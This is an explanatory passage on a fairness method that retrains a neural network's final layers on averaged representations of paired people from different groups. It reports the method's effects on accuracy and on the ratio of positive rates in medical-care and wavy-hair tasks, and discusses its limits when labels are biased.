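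Full independence is also hard to achieve in a neural network, and removing group information can remove useful information too. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) left the biased representation in place and retrained only the layers that turn it into a prediction. They trained an ordinary network, froze its earlier layers, and paired people who had the same label but belonged to different groups. For a pair with internal features $z_1$ and $z_2$ and predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the first network, they trained the later layers to predict the average $(p_1+p_2)/2$ from the average $(z_1+z_2)/2$.

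Averaging two people's representations blurs the signs of group membership, so the new layers are less likely to rely on them. Training also penalized predictions that changed as the mixture shifted from one person towards the other.

The main version retrained the last two layers, and a variant retrained only the last. The researchers tested both on predicting who would use a lot of medical care, with white and non-white people as the groups, and on recognising wavy hair in photographs of men and women. In the table, a ratio of 1 means both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.

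| Task and layers retrained | Accuracy | Ratio of positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care, none | 86.2% | 0.866 |
| Medical care, last two | 83.9% | 0.964 |
| Medical care, final only | 83.7% | 0.971 |
| Wavy hair, last two | 66.8% | 0.836 |
| Wavy hair, final only | 64.1% | 0.966 |

Retraining only the final layer gave the more equal rates on both tasks but reduced accuracy somewhat further. In a separate analysis of the income data, the researchers compared the direction in the features that predicted being male with the direction that raised the predicted chance of a high income. The similarity between the two directions fell from 0.272 to 0.075 after retraining. The features still encoded gender, but the prediction relied on it much less. Karvonen and Marks achieved something similar in hiring models by editing the features instead of the layers that use them.

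As with those edits, success doesn't show that the original gaps came from the representation. The method also relies on the labels to form pairs. If reviewers wrongly failed a qualified B, the method would pair that person with an A who also had a negative label, and the new layers would learn to give both a low score.

Du and colleagues did not retrain the last layers on corrected labels. Doing so would keep the representation fixed, and it might require only a fairly small set of carefully checked cases because those layers have relatively few weights.
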